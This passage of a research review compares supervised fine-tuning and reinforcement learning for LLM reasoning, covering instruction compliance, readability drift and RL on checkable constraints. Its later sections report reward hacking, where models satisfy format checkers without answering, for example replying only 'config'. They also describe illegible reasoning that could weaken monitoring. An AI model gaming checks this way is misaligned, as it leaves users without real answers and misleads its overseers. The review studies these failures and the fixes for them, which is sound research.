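| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

The weakest model gained almost nothing from RL alone, but adding SFT before DAPO raised its score by 7 points. For the strongest model, adding SFT raised the score by 1.0 point with GRPO and lowered it by 0.1 with DAPO. Yu and colleagues attribute this difference to weak models producing too few correct rollouts.

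The source of the SFT data may also have contributed. The worked solutions came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a 32-billion-parameter version of it, so the strongest student was learning partly from its own output. A better teacher might have helped it more. The experiment shows that a moderate amount of SFT need not limit RL, but it doesn't test heavy over-training, since all the models had three passes over the SFT data.

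### When stronger SFT gives a stronger final model

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the better SFT model stayed ahead after RL. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. The larger datasets had more problems, and the largest also had several solutions to each. They then ran the same RL procedure on two of these models and on a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The gap between their own two models on AIME 2024 narrowed from 6.6 points before RL to 1.6 points after.

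The remaining lead is not much larger than the noise, since Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of each AIME score at 0.7 points. The result is therefore better evidence that RL narrows the differences between SFT models than that it preserves them. Still, starting RL from the stronger SFT model did no harm, even though accuracy during SFT had kept rising until the fifth or sixth pass over the data. This model may have differed from the over-trained models above because much of its strength came from more varied data. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for looking at the variety of problems but neglecting the variety of solutions to each one.

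A narrow SFT model may also need different RL settings. A higher temperature makes the model sample more evenly among possible tokens, so its rollouts are more varied. Liu and colleagues ran one stage of RL on the same SFT model at three temperatures. The model reached 64.6% on AIME 2024 at 0.6, 67.6% at 0.85 and 65.3% at 1.0. They recommend choosing the temperature that keeps entropy near 0.3. Some apparent limits of an SFT checkpoint may therefore come from the RL settings.

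Zhang and colleagues changed SFT itself to prepare a model for RL. In RL the model continues from its own tokens, so an SFT example is of little use if it leads to a continuation that the model would almost never write. Their method, PEAR, multiplies the loss on each reference token by a weight. Apart from a discount factor, the weight of token $t$ is

$$G_t = \prod_{j>t} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

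where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the example. Suppose two more tokens follow token $t$. The writer gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, a product of 0.72, while the model in training gives them 0.1 and 0.2, a product of 0.02. The weight is 0.02/0.72, or about 0.03, so this token has almost no influence on the update. In practice, PEAR keeps the weights within fixed bounds.

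On a set of logic puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 13.1% after ordinary SFT and RL, and 38.3% when PEAR replaced ordinary SFT. On AIME 2025, the pass@8 of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model after RL rose from 5% to 35%, though the test has only 30 problems, so the gain is nine problems. A possible drawback is that PEAR gives less weight to steps the model would not have taken by itself, which are the steps distillation can add.

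Reweighting the SFT loss can reduce the gains from later RL. *PriFT* (2026) compared ordinary SFT with DFT, which gives more weight to tokens the model already considers likely. DFT produced the better SFT checkpoint, but that checkpoint gained less from RL, especially on pass@16. The paper's own method, also called PriFT, stays closer to the pretrained model than DFT does and had the best overall results after RL.

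SFT before RL can also improve qualities that accuracy doesn't measure. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied two of these in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut a model's chain of thought short to test whether its answer depends on the chain, and they tested whether another model could reach the answer from the chain alone. After RL without SFT, the first measure fell on 19 of 40 tasks and the second on 17. A small amount of SFT on good reasoning before RL raised both. Adding rewards for the two qualities during RL also raised both, without SFT.

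### Training with both signals at once

A developer who combines the two losses in a single stage doesn't have to decide when SFT should stop. SRFT (supervised reinforcement fine-tuning), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is one such method. Every batch contains both worked solutions and the model's own rollouts, and the loss is, in simplified form,

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

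with a weight $w$ that depends on the model's current entropy. Suppose a problem comes with a solution by DeepSeek-R1, and all eight of the model's rollouts fail. GRPO alone would learn nothing from this group, but the SFT term still makes the worked solution more likely. Once some rollouts succeed, the RL term reinforces them as well, including any that solve the problem in a different way.

SRFT and several similar methods reported better results than SFT followed by RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of this advantage to faulty baselines. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, discarded all but the first part of each batch's gradient in certain configurations. A second bug, in the training framework OpenRLHF, weighted parts of a batch incorrectly. The DeepSpeed bug caused most of the loss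 in scores. It affected the SFT baselines but not the mixed methods, which ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed. The OpenRLHF bug was also in the code of at least two of the mixed methods. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0.

The SFT baseline for SRFT had a different weakness, a learning rate ten times lower than in the other studies. When Limozin and colleagues used the higher rate, SRFT's lead over SFT alone shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1. When they added RL after the corrected SFT, the two-stage model averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with SRFT's published 53.2. Even a version with 50 RL steps instead of 500 beat all the mixed methods on mathematics.

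The comparison is not perfectly even, since Limozin and colleagues ran their own baseline three times but took SRFT's scores from its paper. That probably didn't put SRFT at a disadvantage, because when they retrained LUFFY, another mixed method, it scored 46.3, below its published 50.1.

On Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen much less mathematics in pretraining, the two-stage model averaged 43.7 and the best mixed method averaged 21.5. After SFT, the two-stage model started RL earning about 60% of the possible reward, while the mixed methods started near zero and improved slowly. So for this model at least, a separate SFT stage made RL far more productive.

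SRFT did keep an advantage on three tests of science and general knowledge, where its published average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 62.5, compared with 59.9 for SFT followed by RL. None of the other four mixed methods in the comparison beat the two-stage model on these tests.

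## What training for reasoning does to instruction compliance and readability

Almost every score so far in this comparison of SFT and RL measures whether an answer was correct. A model can improve on that measure while getting worse at keeping to thirty words or staying in English, and a reward for correct answers does not reflect the loss. Jin and colleagues' model lost about 9 points on IFEval during SFT on worked reasoning, and the RL that followed neither added to the loss nor reversed it. That result is evidence against the slogan, which blames RL for such losses. This section uses "format" to mean first instruction compliance, then readability.

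### Compliance before and after training on mathematics

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark that adds checkable constraints to mathematics problems. Its 420 prompts range from grade-school exercises to AIME problems, and equal numbers have one, two and three constraints. The 15 constraints limit the response's length, require a particular language or keyword, fix the layout (no commas, all lower case, exactly three bullet points) or prescribe how the response begins or ends. MathIF separately scores whether a response meets all its constraints, what share it meets, and whether its answer is right.

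Fu and colleagues tested 23 public reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, complied fully with 50.7% of prompts, and 17 of the 23 did so for fewer than 40%. Most models also solved fewer problems when the prompt included constraints.

Results from public models do not establish whether SFT or RL is responsible for lower compliance. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had only SFT, complied fully with 42.6% of prompts, compared with 15.5% for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which had only RL. But s1-32B, another SFT-only model of the same size, scored 21.0%. DeepSeek's SFT data included writing and other general tasks, whereas s1 was trained on a small set of reasoning examples. The content of the data may therefore matter as much as the method.

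Fu and colleagues also trained models themselves, using about 40,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used 18,000 correct solutions with long chains of thought, all generated by QwQ-32B. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and in one version they added a bonus of 0.1 for putting the reasoning inside tags.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Full compliance (%) | Constraints met (%) | Mathematics (%) |
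|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 33.13 | 13.59 |
| SFT | 7.86 | 21.03 | 23.10 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.62 | 21.07 | 32.82 |
| RL | 10.48 | 27.26 | 28.39 |
| RL with the format bonus | 14.52 | 32.50 | 24.80 |

Mathematics improved and compliance fell in every run. SFT halved full compliance, while RL alone cut it by about a third, and RL after SFT made almost no further difference. This contradicts the slogan that SFT supplies compliance and RL reduces it. SFT and RL differ by only 11 prompts in full compliance, but they differ more clearly in the share of constraints met.

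The effect of the format bonus is odd, because no constraint in MathIF requires reasoning tags. The tags may help by separating the reasoning from the answer. The model trained with the bonus also learned less mathematics, so the training may have changed it less. On the two Qwen2.5-Math models in the study, the bonus barely changed compliance.

These runs cannot show how much compliance a well-trained assistant would lose, because the models complied so rarely to begin with. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, complied fully with only 67 of the 420 prompts before training, and the other three models started between 9% and 10%. After SFT, all four scored between 7.9% and 8.1%. This looks like a floor, since a model that ignores its instructions will still sometimes stay under 500 words by chance. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT and RL lowered full compliance by about the same amount, to 8.1% and 7.9%. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B,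 SFT also lowered the mathematics score, from 18.9% to 14.4%.

### The distance between instruction and answer

Fu and colleagues found lower compliance in responses with longer chains of thought. They suggest that long reasoning hurts compliance because it puts more text between the instruction and the final answer. The correlation is weak evidence for this by itself, because hard problems produce longer chains and compliance was also lower on hard problems.

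A better test keeps the problems the same and varies how long the model reasons. Whenever DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning, researchers added the word "Wait", which made it continue. As they increased the number of these interruptions from two to eight, the model met a steadily smaller share of the constraints on grade-school problems.

They also trained the same model further with RL, using different limits on response length. Responses over the limit earned no reward, so the model learned to be brief when the limit was low.

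| Maximum length during RL | Full compliance (%) | Constraints met (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this RL | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

With the tightest token limit, compliance rose slightly above its starting level, but the mathematics score fell by 7 points. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens lowered compliance without improving mathematics, so some of the loss in compliance was avoidable. However, the differences between rows are small, and the highest and lowest counts of full compliance differ by only 20 prompts.

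If the distance between the constraint and the answer is the problem, repeating the constraint just before the answer should help. This raised Qwen3-32B's full compliance from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered its correct answers from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's share of constraints met barely rose, from 32.3% to 33.1%, while its correct answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. Distance therefore explains part of the failure in a model that can follow such constraints, but a reminder does little for a model that has never learned to follow them.

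A chain of thought can lower compliance without any further training. When Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told 14 models to reason step by step before answering, in *When Thinking Fails*, IFEval scores fell for 13 of them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. While writing their answers, the models also put less attention weight on the words of the constraint, as the distance explanation predicts.

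Reasoning helped with some constraints, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model focused on the content and broke a word limit, or added an explanation the prompt had ruled out. The losses were much smaller in models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% against 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The two DeepSeek models also differ in other parts of their training, so reasoning may not account for all of the difference between their scores.

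Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison, because a user can switch their thinking on or off without changing the weights. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval on five sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and with it off. Strict prompt-level accuracy was 0.6 to 3.5 points lower with thinking on. Of four Tencent Hunyuan models, three improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points with thinking on, and the fourth did not change.

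These averages combine gains on some prompts with losses on others. Switching Qwen3's thinking on or off changed the result for between 10% and 20% of prompts, either from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Thinking raised success by 5.3 points on constraints that require planning, such as counting or coordinating parts of the response. It lowered success by 8.5 points on constraints that a single stray character can break, such as a ban on commas. Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally make such a split suspect, but all four Hunyuan models then showed the same pattern.

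Much of the loss on exact constraints came from longer final answers, which leave more room for mistakes. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank to about 2 points. Models also broke planning constraints that their reasoning had addressed. When thinking made a model fail a planning constraint that it otherwise met, its reasoning was on average more relevant to that constraint than in any other group of responses.

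Models follow instructions about their reasoning far less often than instructions about their answers. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired 300 questions with instructions such as "When reasoning, refrain from the use of any commas". Six open models followed them in 15.6% of cases on average, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the answer. None ever reasoned in JSON or in capitals when told to. They were better at reasoning in a requested language, which DeepSeek-R1 did every time.

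These failures probably occur because neither a reward for the final answer nor ordinary worked solutions require the reasoning to follow the user's instructions. SFT on synthetic examples whose reasoning did follow such instructions raised the compliance of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 11% to 27%. SFT can therefore teach this kind of compliance when the examples show it, though it only partly succeeded here.

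These benchmark scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so their absolute level is probably out of date. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests newer models on a related skill, exact operations on characters. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was more accurate without thinking than with it. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on the four tasks where it was already close to perfect. Exact form is therefore still a problem, but these results are only weak evidence of how well 2026 models follow a user's constraints.

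### Why imitation usually disturbs more than RL

Switching thinking on lowers Qwen3's instruction-compliance scores by a few points. Training can lower such scores far more, as Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, which already complied fairly well, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned through GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. Two others learned to imitate correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, which wrote one set with thinking on and the other with thinking off.

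| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 69.2 |
| SFT on solutions with thinking | 52.0 | 42.3 |
| SFT on solutions without thinking | 16.0 | 41.4 |
| RL | 55.7 | 70.0 |

RL gave the largest gain in mathematics without reducing instruction compliance, while both SFT-trained copies of the model lost more than 26 points on IFEval. The copy trained on solutions without reasoning traces lost slightly more than the other, so a long chain of thought between the instruction and the answer cannot be the main cause of the loss.

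Some of the loss may come from broken responses. On HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of spotting fabricated statements, both SFT copies scored below 4%, far worse than guessing, so unreadable answers are again the likely cause. IFEval is less vulnerable to this problem because it checks the response directly rather than extracting an answer, although a response that never ends would fail there too.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation for the difference in *RL's Razor*. A new task usually has many good solutions, and they argue that on-policy RL tends to find the one closest to the original model, as measured by KL divergence, while SFT moves the model toward whichever solution its training examples demonstrate.

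For example, a model might see a handwritten digit and have to answer with any digit of the same parity. Shown a 4, it answers "4" with probability 30%, "8" with probability 2%, and an odd digit the rest of the time. RL can reinforce only answers that the model samples. In the ideal case, it reduces the probability of odd digits to zero and scales up the correct answers in proportion, which gives 94% for "4" and 6% for "8". The KL divergence of this solution from the original model is $\ln(1/0.32) = 1.14$.

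Suppose an SFT dataset gives "8" as the reference answer. The fine-tuned model then always answers "8", with a divergence of $\ln(1/0.02) = 3.91$. Both models are always right, but SFT has moved the model more than three times as far as RL did. If the reference had been "4", the divergence would have been 1.20, only slightly more than with RL.

The same reasoning holds in general. Let $p$ be the original distribution over responses, $p_{\text{correct}}$ the same distribution after removing wrong responses and rescaling, and $q$ any distribution that contains only correct responses. Then

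$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{correct}}) + \ln\frac{1}{P(\text{correct})}$$

The second term does not depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q = p_{\text{correct}}$, so $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the closest perfect solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL converges to the closest available solution when rewards are 0 or 1 and the set of possible models is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The set of models a neural network can represent is generally not convex, so the theorem only suggests what RL tends to do.

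To test whether distance from the original model predicts forgetting, the researchers used the parity task. They first trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, then continued with digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Forgetting rose along the same curve for SFT and RL as KL divergence from the original model on the parity task increased, and the curve explained 96% of the variation. They then worked out which labels would solve the task with the least divergence. Training on those labels with SFT caused even less forgetting than RL, which is strong evidence that the solution a model learns matters more than the algorithm used to train it.

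The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was looser in language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. RL barely changed the average score on six older benchmarks, including IFEval, while SFT improved performance on the new task but reduced it on the old ones.

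They also tried an on-policy method that rewards correct responses but never penalises wrong ones. It caused as little forgetting as GRPO, so the protection seems to come from training the model on its own responses. The theory does not quite match the experiments, because the theorem is about minimising the divergence of the new model from the old one, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence of the old model from the new. On the digit task, the two predicted forgetting almost equally well.

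Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic game, and measured its average change on other tasks, including instruction following and safety. SFT on a larger Llama model's solutions raised the Countdown score by 25.5 points but lowered the average on the other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points and the average on the other tasks by 0.5. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made little difference, which suggests that GRPO preserves other abilities because it trains on the model's own samples.

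SFT can also avoid some of this forgetting. Chen and colleagues had the model generate new responses at the start of each pass over the data, then fine-tuned it on the correct ones. The model forgot little or nothing and still matched ordinary SFT on the new task.

### Where the argument breaks down

KL divergence predicted forgetting less reliably in Chen and colleagues' results than in the digit task. Its correlation with forgetting in their results was 0.52. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, SFT on another model's responses produced a divergence of 9.2 and lowered performance on other tasks by 11.9 points. SFT on the model's own correct responses, collected once before training, produced a divergence of 3.0 but lowered performance by 14.0 points.

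That second result fits the theory poorly. Correct responses sampled from the original model come from exactly the distribution $p_{\text{correct}}$, so imitating them should change the model less than any other form of SFT. The model may have learned the particular responses in the dataset instead of the whole distribution, because the dataset had at most five responses per prompt and the model trained on it twice.

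How much a model forgets also depends on the shape of its distribution. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves, using one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model had only one peak, it had to leave the old task to reach the new one, and RL forgot slightly more than SFT (a loss of 0.70 in overlap with the old peak, against 0.64). With two peaks, RL could move the second and leave the first almost unchanged, though it began to forget when the new target was far enough away. A language model probably resembles the two-peak case because it can do many things.

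The formula above gives another reason to expect this. If the original model is right once in 10,000 attempts, even the closest perfect solution has a divergence of 9.2, so no training method can solve such a task and stay near the original model. The experiments that favour RL mostly use tasks that the starting model could already sometimes do.

Staying close on average also does not protect any particular behaviour. RL reduced Qwen2.5-7B's full compliance on MathIF by a third, and Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, found that RL on mathematics raised average compliance on IFEval but reduced the number of prompts on which the model ever complied. On the whole, though, the evidence on instruction compliance goes against the slogan. RL on mathematics sometimes lowers compliance and sometimes raises it, while SFT on mathematics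 lowered it in all the comparisons by Fu and colleagues and by Huan and colleagues.

### Reasoning that people cannot follow

The slogan's criticism of RL holds up better for readability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to the base model having learned both languages in pretraining. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the company measured readability as the share of words in the target language and used that measure as a language-consistency reward during RL.

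To measure the effect of this reward, DeepSeek-AI ran RL with and without it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Without it, language consistency gradually declined. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek-AI published these results only as curves, so the drop in coding scores is hard to state more precisely. The model had already learned from the cold-start data, so SFT on readable examples did not stop RL from making the output less readable.

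The small loss in coding may come partly from how GRPO handles the extra reward. Suppose all eight solutions to a hard programming problem fail, six with reasoning entirely in English and two with reasoning 90% in English. The correctness reward is zero for all eight, so their rewards differ only because of language. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small difference into advantages of +0.58 for the six and −1.73 for the two, the same as if the six had been right and the two wrong. The update therefore strongly reinforces failed solutions for being in English. DeepSeek-AI did not test this explanation.

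The drift is larger than one would expect from the argument in *RL's Razor*. Suppose 2% of a model's chains mix languages, and that these are right 50% of the time while the others are right 40% of the time. Of the models that always answer correctly, the one closest to the original keeps correct chains in their original proportions, so only 2.5% of its chains would be mixed. A long training run can move the model much further, because chance changes in a habit that hardly affects the reward can accumulate. The KL penalty did not prevent this in R1-Zero or R1, because DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how far the model moved in each stretch, but not in total.

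The reasoning of later models contains stranger things than mixed languages. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reprint a fragment of GPT-5's internal reasoning, uncovered by the evaluation organisation METR, that includes the line "Ear illusions." They also report that Jose (2025) found illegible passages inside otherwise valid chains of thought from leading models. Removing those passages lowered performance considerably, so text that made no sense to a person was apparently useful to the model.

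Milder cases occur in ordinary prose. Users have built a translator for the clipped style of Anthropic's Claude models. It turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". These examples do not establish that RL is the cause, since the models have been through many kinds of training.

Researchers do not agree on how to measure the readability of a model's reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies test whether a person can follow the reasoning, often using an AI judge in place of the person, while others test whether a weaker model can use the reasoning to catch bad answers. A chain of reasoning can read smoothly and still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in.

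Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the KL divergence of the model from a fixed distribution of human language, and prove that RLVR places no upper limit on it. The expected reward depends only on how often the final answer is right:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $z$ is the chain of thought and $y$ is the answer. The model can shift probability from readable chains to unreadable ones that reach the same answers, and the reward stays the same. As the probability of the readable chains approaches zero, the drift grows without limit.

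SFT cannot make the readable chains in its training data arbitrarily unlikely while its loss keeps falling. If a readable chain makes up 5% of the training data and the model assigns it probability $e^{-1000}$, that chain alone adds 50 to the expected loss. Drift in any SFT run is therefore bounded, but the bound depends on the examples and could be very loose if they are hard to read.

This does not contradict *RL's Razor*. The proof covers every sequence of models whose reward never falls, including sequences that no real algorithm would follow. It shows that a model can drift without its reward falling, while the argument about the closest solution concerns which solutions RL tends to reach.

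Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift caps reward, and conclude that developers cannot keep reasoning readable at the frontier without losing performance. I think the theorem supports less than that. Their measure covers the answer as well as the chain of thought, so a model that wrote perfectly clear English and was always right would have infinite drift, because it would never make the mistakes people sometimes make. They acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model that kept to human reasoning would have to attach right answers to wrong arguments. The model could instead write a correct argument in plain language, which would be rare among people but still readable.

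In their experiments, models drifted more under RL than under SFT when the task was new to them and RL could not simply bring out something the base model already did. On such tasks, even the closest solution is far from the base model. Separate RL runs from the same model on the same data developed different language habits. A second model trained on the same problems may therefore be unable to follow the first one's reasoning, which would make it a poor monitor.

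## What happens when reinforcement learning rewards formatting

Developers can use RL to reward instruction compliance directly, because a program can check a word limit as easily as a final answer. "Format" here means instruction compliance, except where a mathematics verifier requires the answer in a box.

### Training on checkable constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues developed a training method alongside IFBench. They take an ordinary request from an SFT dataset and append up to six constraints that don't contradict one another. A short Python function checks each constraint, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. If a prompt has four equally weighted constraints, a response that meets three gets three quarters of the full reward, so GRPO can learn even from a group in which no rollout meets every constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new constraint types for training, called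 IFTrain, which appear in neither IFEval nor IFBench, and in most runs they added IFEval's 25.

They compared this method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Both methods used the same prompts and checkers, and both started from Tülu 3 8B, either straight after SFT or after SFT and an earlier round of DPO.

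| Starting point | Training | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| After SFT | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| After SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| After SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO beat DPO by 9 to 10 points on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data, but by only 1 to 3 points on IFBench. DPO was also at a disadvantage because each preference pair needs one response that meets every constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues collected responses from five models, and the best model met every constraint on only 26% of prompts.

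With the best settings, RL raised the Tülu 3 model from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Llama-3.1-8B, the base model behind Tülu 3, reached 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench after RL alone, which shows that compliance doesn't have to come from SFT. Its higher IFBench score isn't evidence that SFT does harm, because the base models reasoned before answering and had up to 10,240 tokens, while the Tülu runs had 2,048.

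A model trained with RL can also learn a constraint too narrowly, much as SFT models did on the puzzles with unchanging prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues trained one model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits below 20, and they shifted the ranges for other constraints in a similar way. The model complied less often than one whose training range included the test range. Widening the training range beyond the test values did no harm and often helped.

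### Passing the check without answering

None of these checkers tests whether the response answers the request. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the trained model was asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The response also had to contain at least 972 words, several highlighted passages and a few unrelated keywords such as "shoulder" and "interview". The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never mentioned the profit.

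More often, the reward favours responses that say very little. Suppose each sentence a model writes has a 5% chance of containing a forbidden comma. A ten-sentence answer then passes 60% of the time and a one-sentence answer 95% of the time, so GRPO reinforces short answers. Some IFTrain constraints strengthen this effect. One forbids repeating any word, and three require the model to copy the request instead of answering it.

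Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) report in *LIFT* that as Qwen2.5-7B trained on IFTrain, its median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390, while its reward reached the maximum.

Highly capable models can also pass a format check without answering the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave frontier models the IFBench prompts and had three other models rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the underlying request. On a prompt that required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro got full credit from the checker for replying "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The raters gave that response 2.0, compared with 9.3 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint. Across the models tested, higher compliance tended to go with worse answers.

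Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints, before and after RL that included constraint training. In every pair, the later checkpoint followed constraints better but gave worse answers. The RL stage also covered other tasks, so these pairs alone can't show that constraint training was the cause. In the researchers' own controlled runs, five Qwen3 and Tülu 3 configurations trained only on constraints all showed the same pattern. One model had to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. Before RL it gave a decent explanation that already met the constraint, and after RL its whole answer was "config".

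Their diagnosis starts from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and response $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The checker estimates the first factor, whether the response meets the constraints, but the reward doesn't include the second, how plausible the response is as an answer to the request without those constraints.

The obvious repair is to add that second factor to the reward, using the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to the response before RL:

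$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

When Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, the model learned to repeat itself, because repetition is very predictable. Its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 reached with the checker's reward alone.

Their method, CALIF, therefore rewards a response for being within a normal range of likelihood. Before RL, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The average log-probabilities of those two answers, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, usually form the lower and upper bounds. If $v$ is the share of constraints that a response meets, its reward is

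$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell(y) < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}\{v>0\} & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell(y) \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell(y) > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the bounds for a prompt are −1.5 and −0.8, and three responses pass the checker. A one-word answer averaging −6 gets a reward of 1.0, a proper answer averaging −1.2 gets 1.1, and a repetitive answer averaging −0.4 gets nothing.

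When all the rollouts pass the checker, GRPO magnifies the small differences in reward that remain, which can come from a language-consistency reward. This probably explains why bonuses from 0.001 to 1.0 all preserved quality.

| Average of five model configurations | Constraint satisfaction on IFBench (%) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| RL with the checker's reward | 44.9 | 2.96 |
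| RL with CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved answer quality but kept less than half of the gain in compliance. In the tests on Qwen3-1.7B, both bounds were needed to preserve quality. Without the lower bound, quality fell as far as with the checker alone, and without the upper bound it fell to 3.51. A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute, because preserving quality that way left compliance only 0.8 points above its starting level.

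CALIF also helped on tests with written grading criteria, which cover content as well as form. Models trained with it beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained with the checker alone did so in 14. But likelihood under the old model measures how typical an answer is, not how good it is. CALIF mainly keeps RL from making answers worse, and an average of 4.59 out of 10 is still mediocre.

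Other fixes use a model to evaluate the content. Pyatkin and colleagues added a general preference model, raising the reward for compliant responses that it scored highly and lowering the reward for other compliant responses. The score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, had dropped from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding the preference model raised it to 31.6 but lowered the IFBench score from 44.6% to 30%. In *VerIF* (2025), the reward combines program checks with a language model's judgement. Removing the language model cut the score on CFBench, a test graded by checklist, from 72 to 59, and the IFEval score from 84.5 to 74.7.

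Goldstein and colleagues made content one of the constraints. Their training prompts ask for a document that meets set requirements, for example that one section trace the origins of the ice hockey world championships and be in German. A language model judges the content, which determines most of the reward. Responses didn't collapse in length, even when the prompts had the same layout as IFTrain's. The gain on IFBench was again smaller, at 0.8 points compared with 16.0 after training on IFTrain, though part of that difference comes from IFTrain's closer resemblance to the test. In the experiments by Yoon and by Pyatkin, more than half of the IFBench gain disappeared once the reward also depended on the answer, which suggests that much of what models learn from checker-only rewards is to give up on the request.

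### Training for one goal, then the other

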